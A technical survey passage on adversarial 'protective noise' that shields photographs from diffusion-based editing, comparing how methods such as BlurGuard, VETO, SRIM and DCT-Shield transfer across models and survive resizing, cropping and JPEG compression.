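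Adversarial noise transfers between models with a similar encoder and a new denoiser, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, but the transfer seems to depend on the loss. One inference is that the noise transfers because the encoders are similar. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that attacks do little when they bypass the encoder, and with the results for PhotoGuard and Mist. A direct test would replace only the denoiser, then replace only the encoder. DiT-XL/2, which combines Stable Diffusion's encoder with a transformer, would be a natural target for noise computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

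A shared name or ancestor is a poorer guide to transfer than a shared encoder. FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 have different encoders, as do Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The pixel-space version of FLUX.2 klein descends directly from the latent version but has no encoder, so VETO's noise may have little effect on it, even though it works on Klein-4B.

An owner who expects edits from an unrelated editing model can include that model as a second surrogate. Grebe and colleagues did this for FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, which have different encoders and denoisers, by scaling the two gradients to the same size and averaging them. With 200 updates and a perturbation budget of 8/255, 1.7% of edits succeeded on FLUX.2 and 20.3% on FIBO-Edit. Raising the budget to 12/255 reduced the FIBO-Edit rate to 7.7% but increased the LPIPS of the protected pictures from 0.16 to 0.26.

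## Transfer to different architectures and commercial services

When an adversary uses a model from another developer, the image owner may know little about it. Its encoder is different, its denoiser may be a transformer instead of a U-Net, and the operator of a commercial service may not disclose either component. Researchers usually study transfer to such models by computing the noise on an older open model, often Stable Diffusion 1.4, and editing the protected images with a newer one.

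### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer image models

BlurGuard is one of the few protections with published scores outside the surrogate's family. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, started from the observation that protective noise consists largely of very fine patterns, which natural photographs contain little of. People hardly notice these patterns, but they stand out in the picture's power spectrum, which measures how much of the variation in a picture is coarse and how much is fine. BlurGuard therefore blurs the noise, though not the picture, before adding it:

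$$\tilde{x} = x + \sum_r M_r \odot G(\delta;\sigma_r)$$

A segmentation model divides the picture into regions, about five on average. The mask $M_r$ is 1 inside region r and 0 elsewhere, and G blurs the noise δ with a strength $\sigma_r$ that can differ between regions. Foliage can then keep finer noise than a clear sky. A penalty controls the amount of blur:

$$L_{\text{freq}} = \max_b\left|\ln\frac{P_b(\tilde{x})}{P_b(x)}\right|$$

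Here $P_b$ is the average power in frequency band b. If the noise doubles the power in the finest band, the penalty is 0.69, even if every other band stays the same. BlurGuard first adjusts the blur strengths for 50 steps, with random noise in place of δ. It then freezes them and adjusts δ for 100 steps, using PhotoGuard's encoder loss plus ten times the penalty.

Kim and colleagues designed BlurGuard mainly to survive purification. For most of their scores, they purified each protected image in seven ways and kept the least protected result. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, BlurGuard was the weakest of five protections before purification, with an FID of 116 compared with 189 to 256 for the others. It was the strongest afterward, at 108 compared with 91 to 98.

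The same study also tested noise computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the text-to-image model that FLUX.1 Kontext builds on. Both targets have newer autoencoders and transformer denoisers trained with flow matching. The test used 80 photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the older editing procedure that adds Gaussian noise to the image's latent encoding. The table gives the FID between edits with and without protection, after purification. Higher values mean more disruption. The first figure in each cell is for noise from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the second is for noise computed on the target itself.

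| Protection | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 113, 122 | 73, 80 |
| AdvDM | 98, 116 | 72, 83 |
| Mist | 120, 119 | 64, 84 |
| Score distillation | 102, 119 | 59, 82 |
| BlurGuard | 118, 125 | 74, 85 |

In every cell, the noise from the old model scores at least 72% as high as the matching noise, and usually much more. This suggests excellent transfer, but the table omits the score of an unprotected picture after the same purification, so it is unclear how much of each score comes from the noise. The unprotected score would not be zero, because compressing or enlarging a clean photograph also changes its edit a little. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it was probably below 29, because a weakened variant of BlurGuard with a budget of 4/255 scored 29. There is no similar evidence for FLUX.1-dev. If the unprotected score there were 50, BlurGuard's transferred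 noise would add only 24 and score distillation's only 9.

The comparison between methods is also hard to interpret. BlurGuard leads PhotoGuard by 5 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and by less than 2 on FLUX.1-dev, but some or all of that lead could come from better survival of purification rather than better transfer. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in a controlled range of frequencies generalises across models. This is plausible, since Guo, Lin and colleagues found that coarse noise changes FLUX.2 edits the most, but scores without purification would test it better.

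Kim and colleagues' distances do not show that any edits failed. Zhao and colleagues saw no useful transfer of noise from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to five editors from other model families. Their example images are compatible with Kim and colleagues' distances if the transferred noise changes details of the edit without preventing it. PhotoGuard's noise did this on FLUX.1 Kontext, even when it was made with that model's own encoder.

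### A face swapper

SimSwap, which replaces the face in a picture with someone else's, differs more from Stable Diffusion 1.4 than the earlier targets do. It is a generative adversarial network, a type of model that produces its output in one pass, without diffusion steps. Kim and colleagues used it to edit portraits protected with noise that again came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they describe BlurGuard's performance as strong.

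The scores don't support this. Swaps made with and without BlurGuard differed by an LPIPS of 0.03 and had a structural similarity of 0.98 out of 1. The protected portraits differed from the originals by the same LPIPS, so the swapped faces had changed no more than the input had. BlurGuard was the best of the six protections in this test by FID, with a score of 32 compared with 14 to 25 for the others, but all six barely affected the result.

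The surrogate was a poor choice for this target. Noise aimed at Stable Diffusion's encoder has no obvious way to affect a model that lacks such an encoder. Face swappers usually use a face-recognition network to capture a person's identity, so an owner could use such a network as the surrogate instead. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 protection called AIR does this and is reported to transfer to independent face swappers. For transfer, a similar component may matter more than a similar overall design, just as a shared encoder seems to matter more than a shared model name.

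### From one video model to another

An adversary can also use a photograph as the first frame of a generated video. In *Anti-I2V*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) designed noise for this case and tested its transfer between three open models: CogVideoX and OpenSora, which have transformer denoisers, and DynamiCrafter, which has a U-Net.

Anti-I2V alters the picture's colour channels but not its brightness, which makes the changes less visible, and it also alters the coarsest quarter of the picture's frequencies. Its loss combines the model's training error with two terms that act on the model's internal features. The first pulls the features in the last three layers towards those of the third layer, which do not yet represent what the picture shows. The second pulls the features in many layers, including those of the encoder, towards the features of an unrelated picture. Vu and colleagues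 used a budget of 16/255 and 200 updates.

One score measures how closely the face in the video matches the photograph, and a second, automatic score called Q-Align measures how good the video looks. Lower values on both mean stronger protection. The noise came from CogVideoX except in the last column.

| Target and measure | No protection | AdvDM | Mist | Anti-I2V | Anti-I2V from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
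| OpenSora, face similarity | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| OpenSora, video quality | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| DynamiCrafter, face similarity | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| DynamiCrafter, video quality | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The first and last columns come from the main test on 1,000 people, and the others from a smaller test on 200, so small differences between them mean little.

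The share of the noise's effect that transfers to another model is a poor measure of how well it protects an image. On OpenSora, Anti-I2V noise computed on CogVideoX lowered face similarity almost as much as noise computed on OpenSora itself, but even the latter only lowered it from 0.60 to 0.46. On DynamiCrafter, only about three fifths of the effect on face similarity carried over, yet the drop was larger, from 0.53 to 0.29.

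The drop in protection is more striking on DynamiCrafter. Noise made on DynamiCrafter itself practically destroyed the video, with a quality score of 0.05, while noise made on CogVideoX left the score at 0.49. Anti-I2V also lost its advantage over older methods there, since Mist and one version of score distillation reduced face similarity slightly more. Vu and colleagues acknowledge the drop. The models' different denoisers may explain it, but the team also had to resize the protected pictures for each model, which could have weakened the noise too.

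AdvDM's noise lowered the quality of OpenSora's videos but did not make the person in them less recognisable. Face similarity was 0.61, slightly higher than without protection. Judged by the quality score alone, AdvDM would seem to transfer about as well as Anti-I2V.

### Looking for noise that depends less on the surrogate

*Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* proposes a method designed to transfer between models, and an owner can add it to many existing protections. One part of the method searches for noise that still works if the loss function changes slightly, and the other searches for noise that still works if the model interprets the instruction slightly differently.

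Let L(δ) be the distance between the edit of the protected picture and the edit of the original. Ordinary projected gradient descent looks for any noise that makes L large. This may lead to a narrow peak, where a small change in δ would lose most of the gain. Another model's loss may have a similar shape but with its peaks in slightly different places, so noise on a broad plateau has a better chance of working on both. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for steepness:

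$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L(\delta) - \lambda\left\|\nabla L(\delta)\right\|_2$$

Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives of a very large network. The algorithm avoids this by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

1. Compute the gradient $g_1$ of the loss at the current noise.
2. Move a small distance h in the direction of $g_1$, and compute the gradient $g_2$ there.
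3. Form $u = g_1 - \frac{\lambda}{h}(g_2 - g_1)$, change each pixel value by one step in the direction of the sign of u, and return any value that exceeds the budget to the limit.
4. At regular intervals, hold the noise fixed and adjust the numerical code of the instruction, within a small budget of its own, until the edit works as well as possible again. Compute the next updates of the noise against this adjusted instruction.

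The formula in the third step applies when the loss rises between the two points, as it normally does. The recommended value of λ/h is 0.3, so u is $1.3g_1 - 0.3g_2$. If the gradient for one pixel value is 1 at both points, u is 1 and the value goes up as usual. If the gradient for another pixel value is 1 at the first point and 5 at the second, u is −0.2 and the value goes down, because raising it would increase the loss but also lead to a much steeper region.

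An earlier method for image classifiers achieves flatness by averaging over many nearby points. When combined here with an attack on the model's cross-attention layers, which link the instruction to the picture, it took 71 seconds per update. The two-point version took 6.5 seconds and gave similar scores.

The tests used 100 pictures and three editors: InstructPix2Pix, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3. The table shows results for the cross-attention attack, which was usually the strongest starting point. Each cell gives the LPIPS between edits of the protected and unprotected pictures, first for the plain attack and then with both additions.

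| Target | Noise from InstructPix2Pix | Noise from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Noise from Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.397, 0.440 | 0.393, 0.406 | 0.346, 0.367 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.482, 0.489 | 0.529, 0.549 | 0.476, 0.490 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.349, 0.366 | 0.363, 0.379 | 0.423, 0.457 |

The additions help in all nine cells and with the other attacks in the paper, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. On Stable Diffusion 3, they raised the score of noise from either of the older models by less than 0.02. The right surrogate raised it by 0.06 to 0.07, about four times as much. The plain attack with the right surrogate still does better there than the attack with both additions and the wrong surrogate.

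The results across surrogates fit the encoder explanation. Plain noise generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked on its descendant InstructPix2Pix almost as well as noise generated with InstructPix2Pix itself. Noise was always less effective when transferred between either of these models and Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different autoencoder.

These tests did not include random noise for comparison, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect was in absolute terms. For noise from Stable Diffusion 1.4 tested on Stable Diffusion 3, the additions lowered the PSNR between the two edits from 20.9 to 19.9 decibels. Harmless random noise gave an even lower PSNR, 19.2 decibels, in PhotoGuard's tests. The models, pictures and budgets differ, so this comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the transferred noise stopped many edits.

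The same is true of one of the paper's examples, in which the instruction was to turn a fisheye lens into a pinhole. With both additions, InstructPix2Pix still made the requested change to the protected picture, but the colours shifted from blue to dark grey. Measured by distance, this colour shift counts as protection. The owner also had an advantage in these tests, because the algorithm takes the editing instruction as an input. One pair of example pictures carried noise computed to resist "Add a lion", and the adversary then asked for a lion. Adjusting the instruction's code covers small variations in how a model processes that request, but not a different request.

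### Several surrogates at once

If the owner can't tell which model the adversary will use, computing the noise on several models is an obvious precaution. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023), an early protection against fine-tuning on pictures of a person, already proposed this for an adversary whose generator is unknown. For a set S of surrogates, the owner solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,L_i(x+\delta)$$

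where $L_i$ is the loss on model i and the weights $w_i$ keep any one model from dominating. Without suitable weights, a model whose gradients are ten times larger than the others' would decide the sign of nearly every pixel change. A stricter version maximises the smallest of the losses, so that a very good result on one model can't make up for a poor one on another.

Neither version contains the model that the adversary will use, unless the owner happens to have included it. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the effect of the noise on a model depends only on how well it lines up with that model's gradient. Suppose also that the gradients are random and equally large, and that any two of them have correlation ρ. If the noise follows the sign of the summed gradients of m surrogates, its effect on each member of the set, and on a model outside it, is

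$$\text{member: }\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}} \qquad \text{non-member: }\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

In both formulas, 1 is the effect of noise computed on that model alone.

| Surrogates | Member, ρ = 0 | Non-member, ρ = 0 | Member, ρ = 0.1 | Non-member, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 71% | 0% | 74% | 13% |
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 44% | 23% |

With two surrogates, the effect on each member is 71% if the models have nothing in common and 74% if they have a little in common. An owner who tested only those two models could hardly tell these cases apart, yet in the first case the noise does nothing to a third model. Adding surrogates increases the effect on a non-member only when ρ is above zero, and even with an unlimited number the effect can't exceed √ρ, or 32% when ρ is 0.1. Each added surrogate also reduces the effect on the other members if the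 noise budget stays the same. Real losses are not linear, and the correlation between real models varies a lot. It is presumably high among variants of FLUX.2 and low between models with unrelated encoders. These details don't change the main result, which is that noise can work on every model in the set by exploiting a separate weakness in each.

Grebe and colleagues provide the clearest example of how well joint optimisation can work against the models it targets. With VETO's noise optimised jointly for FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit at a budget of 12/255, 1.67% of edits succeeded on FLUX.2 and 7.67% on FIBO-Edit, compared with 81% and 58% without protection. Sharing the noise didn't noticeably weaken it on FIBO-Edit, where 10% of edits succeeded with noise optimised for that model alone, though that noise had half as many updates.

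Joint noise is less suitable for owners who care mostly about FLUX.2, since noise computed for that model alone works nearly as well at a third of the budget. Computing joint noise also requires one large GPU for each editor. Because the noise was computed on both editors, the two percentages measure joint protection, not transfer. To test transfer, one could compute the noise on FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit and then edit the images with a third model, such as Qwen-Image or Step1X-Edit. Repeating this with each model left out in turn would show how much a larger set improves protection against a model the owner doesn't have.

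Targeted Ensemble Defense, a method from 2025, comes closer to such a test. It protects against fine-tuning and against two add-ons, IP-Adapter Plus and PhotoMaker, that let a diffusion model depict a person or subject from reference pictures without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues point out that its transfer tests cover only models in the Stable Diffusion and SDXL family, and they grade its evidence as gray-box. They also report that purification weakens the protection.

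*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* uses a similar sum, but over pictures instead of models. It trains a single noise pattern on a whole dataset with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The owner can then protect any new picture very quickly by adding the same pattern, without further optimisation. Summing over pictures keeps the noise from depending on one photograph, but it may still depend on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the only model used in training.

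Its transfer tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and InstructPix2Pix. Zhang and colleagues count these among direct transfers to "architecturally distinct targets" and grade the evidence as black-box. That seems generous, since all three targets use the surrogate's autoencoder or a close relative of it. The results would be better evidence of how widely a universal pattern transfers if the targets included a model with an unrelated encoder, as Kim and colleagues' tests did.

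### Commercial services

An image owner can't add a closed service to the set of surrogate models, because its weights are secret. The service may also resize the picture, rewrite the instruction or refuse the request, and outsiders can't easily distinguish the effects of these steps from those of the model. An edit can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the noise, so it is especially important to compare the result with the same edit on the unprotected image.

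Tests on commercial services are rare. In an August 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues list 34 protections against finished models, including image editors, face swappers, video generators and identity adapters. They grade eight as having black-box evidence. Thirteen have some evidence from outside the laboratory, but for ten of these it comes only from studies in which people viewed the images. The other three are DORMANT, IDProtector and AIR. None of the 34 has evidence of sustained use.

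Even these three provide different kinds of evidence. AIR's outside evidence comes from Amazon's Rekognition service, which compared faces in the swapped pictures. This is a useful independent check, but Rekognition doesn't generate pictures, so the test doesn't show that AIR works against a commercial face swapper. Only DORMANT and IDProtector were tested against commercial generators.

DORMANT, published in 2025, protects photographs against models that animate a person from a sequence of poses. It distorts the features these models use to reproduce the person's appearance and makes successive frames inconsistent with each other. Its developers tested it on six commercial animation services. Vu and colleagues note that it optimises across several surrogate models, which requires a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that its reliance on poses limits it to pose-driven animation.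 Using several surrogates may have helped it transfer to closed services, but confirming that would require testing it with each surrogate removed.

IDProtector, also from 2025, guards against identity adapters, which use a person's likeness from a photograph to generate new pictures. It trains a network to produce the noise, so the owner doesn't have to run an optimisation for every photograph. It was tested on several methods of conditioning a model on an identity and on some closed services. Zhang and colleagues limit the conclusion to the services tested, and the same caution applies to DORMANT. Animation services and identity adapters also have a narrower task than a general editor, which accepts almost any instruction and can often complete part of it without the owner's picture.

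Zhao and colleagues found that protective noise transferred poorly to the general editors ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, which agrees with *MIRAGE*'s negative conclusion about commercial editors. But they generated the noise with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the result is weak evidence about newer protections. Noise generated with FLUX.2, or with FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit together, would be a fairer test of what an image owner can now do.

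Results from commercial services also go out of date quickly. An operator can replace the model without telling its users, and a new autoencoder might defeat previously effective noise in pictures that are already online. A success rate from a service therefore needs a date and, if the operator gives one, a version number. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future tests cover service updates and long-term availability, along with protection strength and visible damage. They also ask researchers to state how each target is related to the surrogate, so that a test on two versions of Stable Diffusion does not count the same as one on an unrelated service.

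*MIRAGE* takes a different approach to commercial services. Grebe and colleagues describe its noise as a way to trigger the service's own moderation, so that the service refuses to edit the picture. The noise then has to transfer to whatever system screens the request, but doesn't need to disrupt the editor. This doesn't work against an adversary who runs an open model on a private computer and can leave out moderation, which is the kind of adversary VETO was designed for. An image owner who expects both kinds of adversary would have to fit both kinds of noise into the same perturbation budget.

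## Loss of the noise through resizing and compression

Most of the tests so far gave the editor the protected file exactly as the owner saved it. In practice, a phone, a website or the editor itself usually shrinks, crops or compresses a picture first, which can weaken the noise. Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023), in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, pointed out early on that the noise can be weakened by accident, for example when a device saves screenshots as JPEG files.

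Resizing is especially hard to avoid. The photos people share are typically 10 to 30 megapixels, while current editors shrink their input to about 0.25 to 4 megapixels before encoding it. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo and colleagues analyse how this affects the noise and propose a protection called SRIM (scale-robust immunisation), which is meant to work at any size the editor chooses.

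### What shrinking removes

If the editor reduces a photo from N megapixels to P, each side shrinks by a factor of $s = \sqrt{N/P}$. For a 12-megapixel photo, s is about 1.7 when P is 4.2 and about 7 when P is 0.25. The owner doesn't know which value will apply.

The noise, like any image, is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. Guo and colleagues measure frequency on a scale where 1 is the finest wave the photo can hold, with light and dark pixels alternating. The loss then follows in four steps:

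1. Waves can run in any direction, so each one corresponds to a point in a disc of radius 1, with broad waves near the centre and fine ones near the edge.
2. The small copy has s times fewer pixels along each side, so the finest wave it can hold has a frequency of 1/s on the original scale.
3. Good resizing software filters out everything finer, which would otherwise turn into false patterns. Only a disc of radius 1/s remains.
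4. If the energy of the noise (its average squared pixel change) is spread evenly over the original disc, the share that survives is the ratio of the two areas:

$$\frac{\pi(1/s)^2}{\pi\cdot 1^2} = \frac{1}{s^2}$$

For the 12-megapixel photo, 35% of the noise's energy remains at s = 1.7, 25% at s = 2 and about 2% at s = 7. Averaging gives the same result. At s = 7, each pixel of the small copy is roughly the average of 49 original pixels. If the noise randomly moves each of those up or down by 4, the changes mostly cancel and the average typically moves by 4/7, less than one step on the 255-point scale.

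Noise that an owner computes at full size can reasonably be approximated as spread evenly across the spectrum. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step changes every pixel value by the same amount, and the result looks much like random noise. Kim and colleagues found that existing protections put more of their noise in fine detail, in which case less than 1/s² survives.

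Guo and colleagues' first theorem adds a second loss. Let w(ν) be the sensitivity of the encoder to a wave of frequency ν in the small copy. The squared change in the code, as a share of the largest the budget allows at that size, is

$$\rho_s = \frac{1}{s^2}\cdot\frac{\overline{w^2}}{w_{\max}^2}$$

The second fraction is the average squared sensitivity divided by its peak. It is below 1 because evenly spread noise puts much of its energy where the encoder hardly responds.

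To check the prediction, Guo and colleagues computed noise at full size on 2-megapixel photos and measured the LPIPS between edits with and without it. The score was 0.157 with no shrinking, 0.077 at s = 2 and 0.044 at s = 3. The size of the change in the code is the square root of its energy, so it should fall as 1/s. If the LPIPS falls at the same rate, the scores at s = 2 and s = 3 should be about 0.079 and 0.052, close to the measured values. Computing noise at full size is slow, taking 57 minutes for a 12.6-megapixel photo.

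### Noise computed for one size

The owner could instead shrink the photo, compute the noise on the small copy and enlarge the noise to fit the original. If the enlargement copies each noise pixel into a block of s by s pixels, and the editor shrinks the photo by the same factor, it averages each block and recovers the noise exactly. Guo and colleagues show that no full-size noise can do better at that size, as long as the resizing computes ordinary weighted averages. The change to each pixel of the small copy is then an average of changes within the budget, so it can't exceed the budget either.

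The difficulty is that the editor may choose another size. If the owner computed the noise for a factor $s_0$ and it sits at the encoder's most sensitive frequency ν\*, then at another factor s it lands at $\nu^* s/s_0$:

$$\rho_s = \frac{w(\nu^* s/s_0)^2}{w_{\max}^2}\quad\text{for } s \le s_0/\nu^*, \qquad \rho_s = 0 \text{ beyond}$$

The FLUX.2 encoder is most sensitive at about 0.2. If the owner of an 11.3-megapixel photo computes the noise on a 1-megapixel copy, $s_0$ is about 3.4. At s = 8, the noise is just below 0.5, where the encoder is less sensitive, and past s = 17 it disappears. The noise therefore works within a range of sizes around the one it was made for.

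Guo and colleagues computed PhotoGuard and Mist noise on 1-megapixel copies and edited the photos with the smallest FLUX.2 model. The window was mostly one-sided in these tests, with both kinds of noise strongest at the mildest shrinking rather than near 3.4. From s = 2 to s = 8, the LPIPS between edits fell from 0.186 to 0.077 for PhotoGuard and from 0.222 to 0.097 for Mist. This fits the earlier finding that the broadest patterns affect edits most, because the enlarged noise is broader in the editor's input when the editor shrinks the photo less.

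### Averaging over sizes

The usual remedy for unknown processing is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). With g for the processing, as before, the owner solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\left[L\big(g(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Each update to the perturbation draws a random transformation g, such as a particular resize, and backpropagates the gradient through it. EditShield, for example, averages over small random changes.

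Protection can be high on average but poor at some sizes. Suppose the encoder responds only to frequencies between 0.1 and 0.3. Noise at a frequency of 0.05 in the full-size photo then works for every s from 2 to 6, but not at 1.7 or 7. Noise at other frequencies could cover those two sizes, but the same energy raises the average more when it targets the sizes in between. Guo and colleagues prove that in their model, maximising the average of ρ puts all the energy at a single frequency. In practice, EOT averages the change in the code instead of its square, which spreads the energy more widely but doesn't make the protection equal at all sizes.

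### Optimising the weakest size

SRIM maximises the result at the worst size instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{s}\;D_s(\delta), \qquad D_s(\delta) = \frac{\left\|\mathcal{E}(R_s(x+\delta)) - \mathcal{E}(R_s x)\right\|_2}{\left\|\mathcal{E}(R_s x)\right\|_2}$$

Here $R_s$ shrinks the picture by a factor of $s$, and $D_s$ is the change in the code relative to the size of the code. Checking every size at every update would take a lot of computation, so SRIM places a few "anchor" sizes across the range, each about 1.4 times the previous one, which gives six for a 12-megapixel photo. After visiting each anchor once, it keeps a running average of $D_s$ at each and draws the next anchor at random, with a strong preference for low averages. If two anchors have averages of 1.4 and 1.5, SRIM draws the first 2.7 times as often as the second. It then varies the chosen size slightly,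 picks one of three resizing filters at random, and updates the noise using only that small copy. The 200 updates take about three minutes for a 17-megapixel photo.

A method must give up some effectiveness to work equally well at all sizes, because energy that suits one size is wasted at another. If S is the largest possible s divided by the smallest, Guo and colleagues prove that the worst-case ρ is at most C/ln S, where C depends only on the encoder's sensitivity. The logarithm grows slowly, so widening the range lowers this bound relatively little. For photos above 4.2 megapixels, S is about 4.1 regardless of the photo's size, because a larger photo changes the largest and smallest s by the same factor. An owner willing to publish a small picture could narrow the range, since an editor that works with at least 0.25 megapixels can shrink a 1-megapixel picture by a factor of 2 at most.

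The main test used 160 photos with a median size of 11.3 megapixels, a budget of 4/255, and the instructions "Make it snowy winter" and "Turn this photo into a watercolor painting". The table gives the LPIPS between edits of the protected and original photos at the worst of the tested sizes, which went up to s = 8. Mist with EOT was the best published method in every row.

| Editor | Best published method | SRIM's loss with EOT | SRIM |
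|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein, 4 billion parameters | 0.192 | 0.382 | 0.463 |
| FLUX.2 klein, 9 billion | 0.184 | 0.367 | 0.450 |
| FLUX.2 dev, 32 billion | 0.166 | 0.319 | 0.386 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.269 |

SRIM's large advantage over the published methods on FLUX.2 comes mostly from its loss function. Replacing Mist's loss function with SRIM's, while keeping EOT, closes about 70% of the gap. Like EditShield, SRIM pushes the code away from the original instead of towards a chosen target. EditShield would therefore have been the most informative published method to compare with SRIM, but Guo and colleagues left it out.

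The case against averaging is also weaker than the theorem suggests. On the smallest model, EOT with SRIM's loss scored 0.473 at s = 2 and 0.502 at s = 6, compared with 0.463 and 0.515 for SRIM. The two differed clearly only at s = 8, where EOT fell to 0.382 and SRIM scored 0.466. For a photo of median size, the range that both methods were set to cover ends at about 6.7, so SRIM mainly protects better just beyond it. Drawing the weakest anchor more often doesn't seem to matter much either. In a test on 40 photos, drawing the anchors almost evenly gave a worst-case score of 0.406, compared with 0.398 for the standard version and 0.360 for EOT. The improvement over EOT seems to come from placing anchors at both ends of the range.

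The results on the three FLUX.2 models are good evidence of transfer to larger denoisers. SRIM uses only the encoder, which all three models share, so Guo and colleagues could use each model to edit the same protected files. At s = 3, the score fell only from 0.487 on the smallest model to 0.460 on the largest, whose denoiser is eight times as large. At s = 8, it fell further, from 0.466 to 0.386.

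This transfer requires access to the encoder used by the editor's family. The test on InstructPix2Pix used that editor's own encoder, so it doesn't show that SRIM transfers between encoders. The theorems also assume that the code changes in proportion to the noise (local linearity) and that the encoder's sensitivity to a wave depends only on its frequency. Local linearity is a good approximation for small changes, but SRIM can change the code by more than the code's own size, so the formulas are more useful for explaining the trends than for predicting exact scores. The scores are distances, and both instructions restyle the whole picture, so the test doesn't show how often an adversary would fail to put a person into a false scene.

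Noise that survives shrinking is also easier to see in a shrunken copy, which is how most people will view the photo. At 1 megapixel, the LPIPS between the protected and original photos was 0.207 for SRIM and 0.153 for Mist with EOT. But SRIM was still well ahead when the visible damage was equal, with a worst-case score of 0.341 at an LPIPS of 0.10, compared with 0.159 for the best published method.

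### Compression

Noise that survives resizing can still be lost to compression. When Guo and colleagues saved the shrunken copies as JPEG files at quality 75, SRIM's worst-case score fell from 0.398 to 0.150. It still scored higher than Mist with EOT (0.101), but most of the protection was gone.

JPEG removes noise differently from shrinking, as *DCT-Shield* explains. The encoder separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at a lower resolution. It splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as the strengths of 64 wave patterns. It then divides each strength by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for finer patterns, which people notice less, and at lower quality settings.

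Suppose a wave has a strength of 43 and the step is 20. The file stores 43/20 = 2.15 rounded to 2, and the decoder restores a strength of 40. If protective noise raises the strength to 47, the file stores 2.35, which also rounds to 2, and the noise disappears. If the noise had instead raised a strength of 48 to 52, the stored value would change from 2 to 3 and the noise would grow from 4 to 20. Faint noise rarely crosses a rounding boundary, so most of it is lost. Rounding can also erase faint broad waves, which resizing would keep.

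This may explain an odd result from 2023. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compressed pictures protected with PhotoGuard and edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The encoder attack lost enough noise to allow stable edits between compression quality 95 and 85, and the whole-process attack failed between 85 and 75. Blurring, rotating or flipping the picture did not restore the edits. A blur should have removed the noise if it consisted only of fine waves, although they caution that blurring also destroys much of the picture. They judged the edits from a few example images, without scores.

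*DCT-Shield* compresses the picture at a quality the owner chooses and then changes the rounded numbers, usually by up to one whole step. A later compression at higher quality uses smaller steps, so the changes largely survive. In tests with InstructPix2Pix at qualities from 65 to 95, DCT-Shield kept more of its effect than PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist and score distillation. The owner still has to guess the lowest quality that any website will use, and preparing for a lower quality makes the noise more visible. The method also relies on the later compression using the same 8-by-8 blocks, which a crop or resize beforehand would shift. However, DCT-Shield did better than the older methods after the researchers cropped 64 pixels from the borders and enlarged the result.

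### Cropping and combined processing

The most detailed figures on ordinary processing come from tests of VETO, which disrupts attention in the editing model. Grebe and colleagues cropped pictures to 93% of their width and height, shrank them to 83% and enlarged them again, rotated them by about 8 degrees, or compressed them at quality 71. They also combined compression with resizing to imitate a social-media platform. The table gives the edit success rate on FLUX.2 as a percentage of the rate for unprotected pictures after the same processing, so 100 means no protection is left.

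| Processing | VETO, 4/255 | with EOT | VETO, 8/255 | with EOT | VETO, 16/255 | with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 26 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Crop | 96 | 58 | 89 | 30 | 74 | 10 |
| Resize | 93 | 47 | 91 | 9 | 79 | 2 |
| Rotation | 95 | 59 | 89 | 35 | 75 | 11 |
| JPEG | 99 | 82 | 94 | 49 | 87 | 10 |
| JPEG and resize | 102 | 93 | 99 | 55 | 91 | 16 |
| *LPIPS of the protected picture* | *0.05* | *0.06* | *0.17* | *0.19* | *0.38* | *0.42* |

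At 4/255, the budget at which VETO got its best results, every kind of processing removed nearly all the protection. The loss of fine detail can't fully explain this, since shrinking a picture to 83% keeps 0.83², or 69%, of evenly spread noise, yet it raised the relative success rate from 4% to 93%. VETO's noise probably also depends on the exact position of each pixel. A test with BlurGuard, which makes the noise smoother, supports this. At 8/255, BlurGuard reduced the rate after resizing from 91% to 9%. It reduced the rate after cropping only from 89% to 76%, because a crop still moves the smoother noise out of place.

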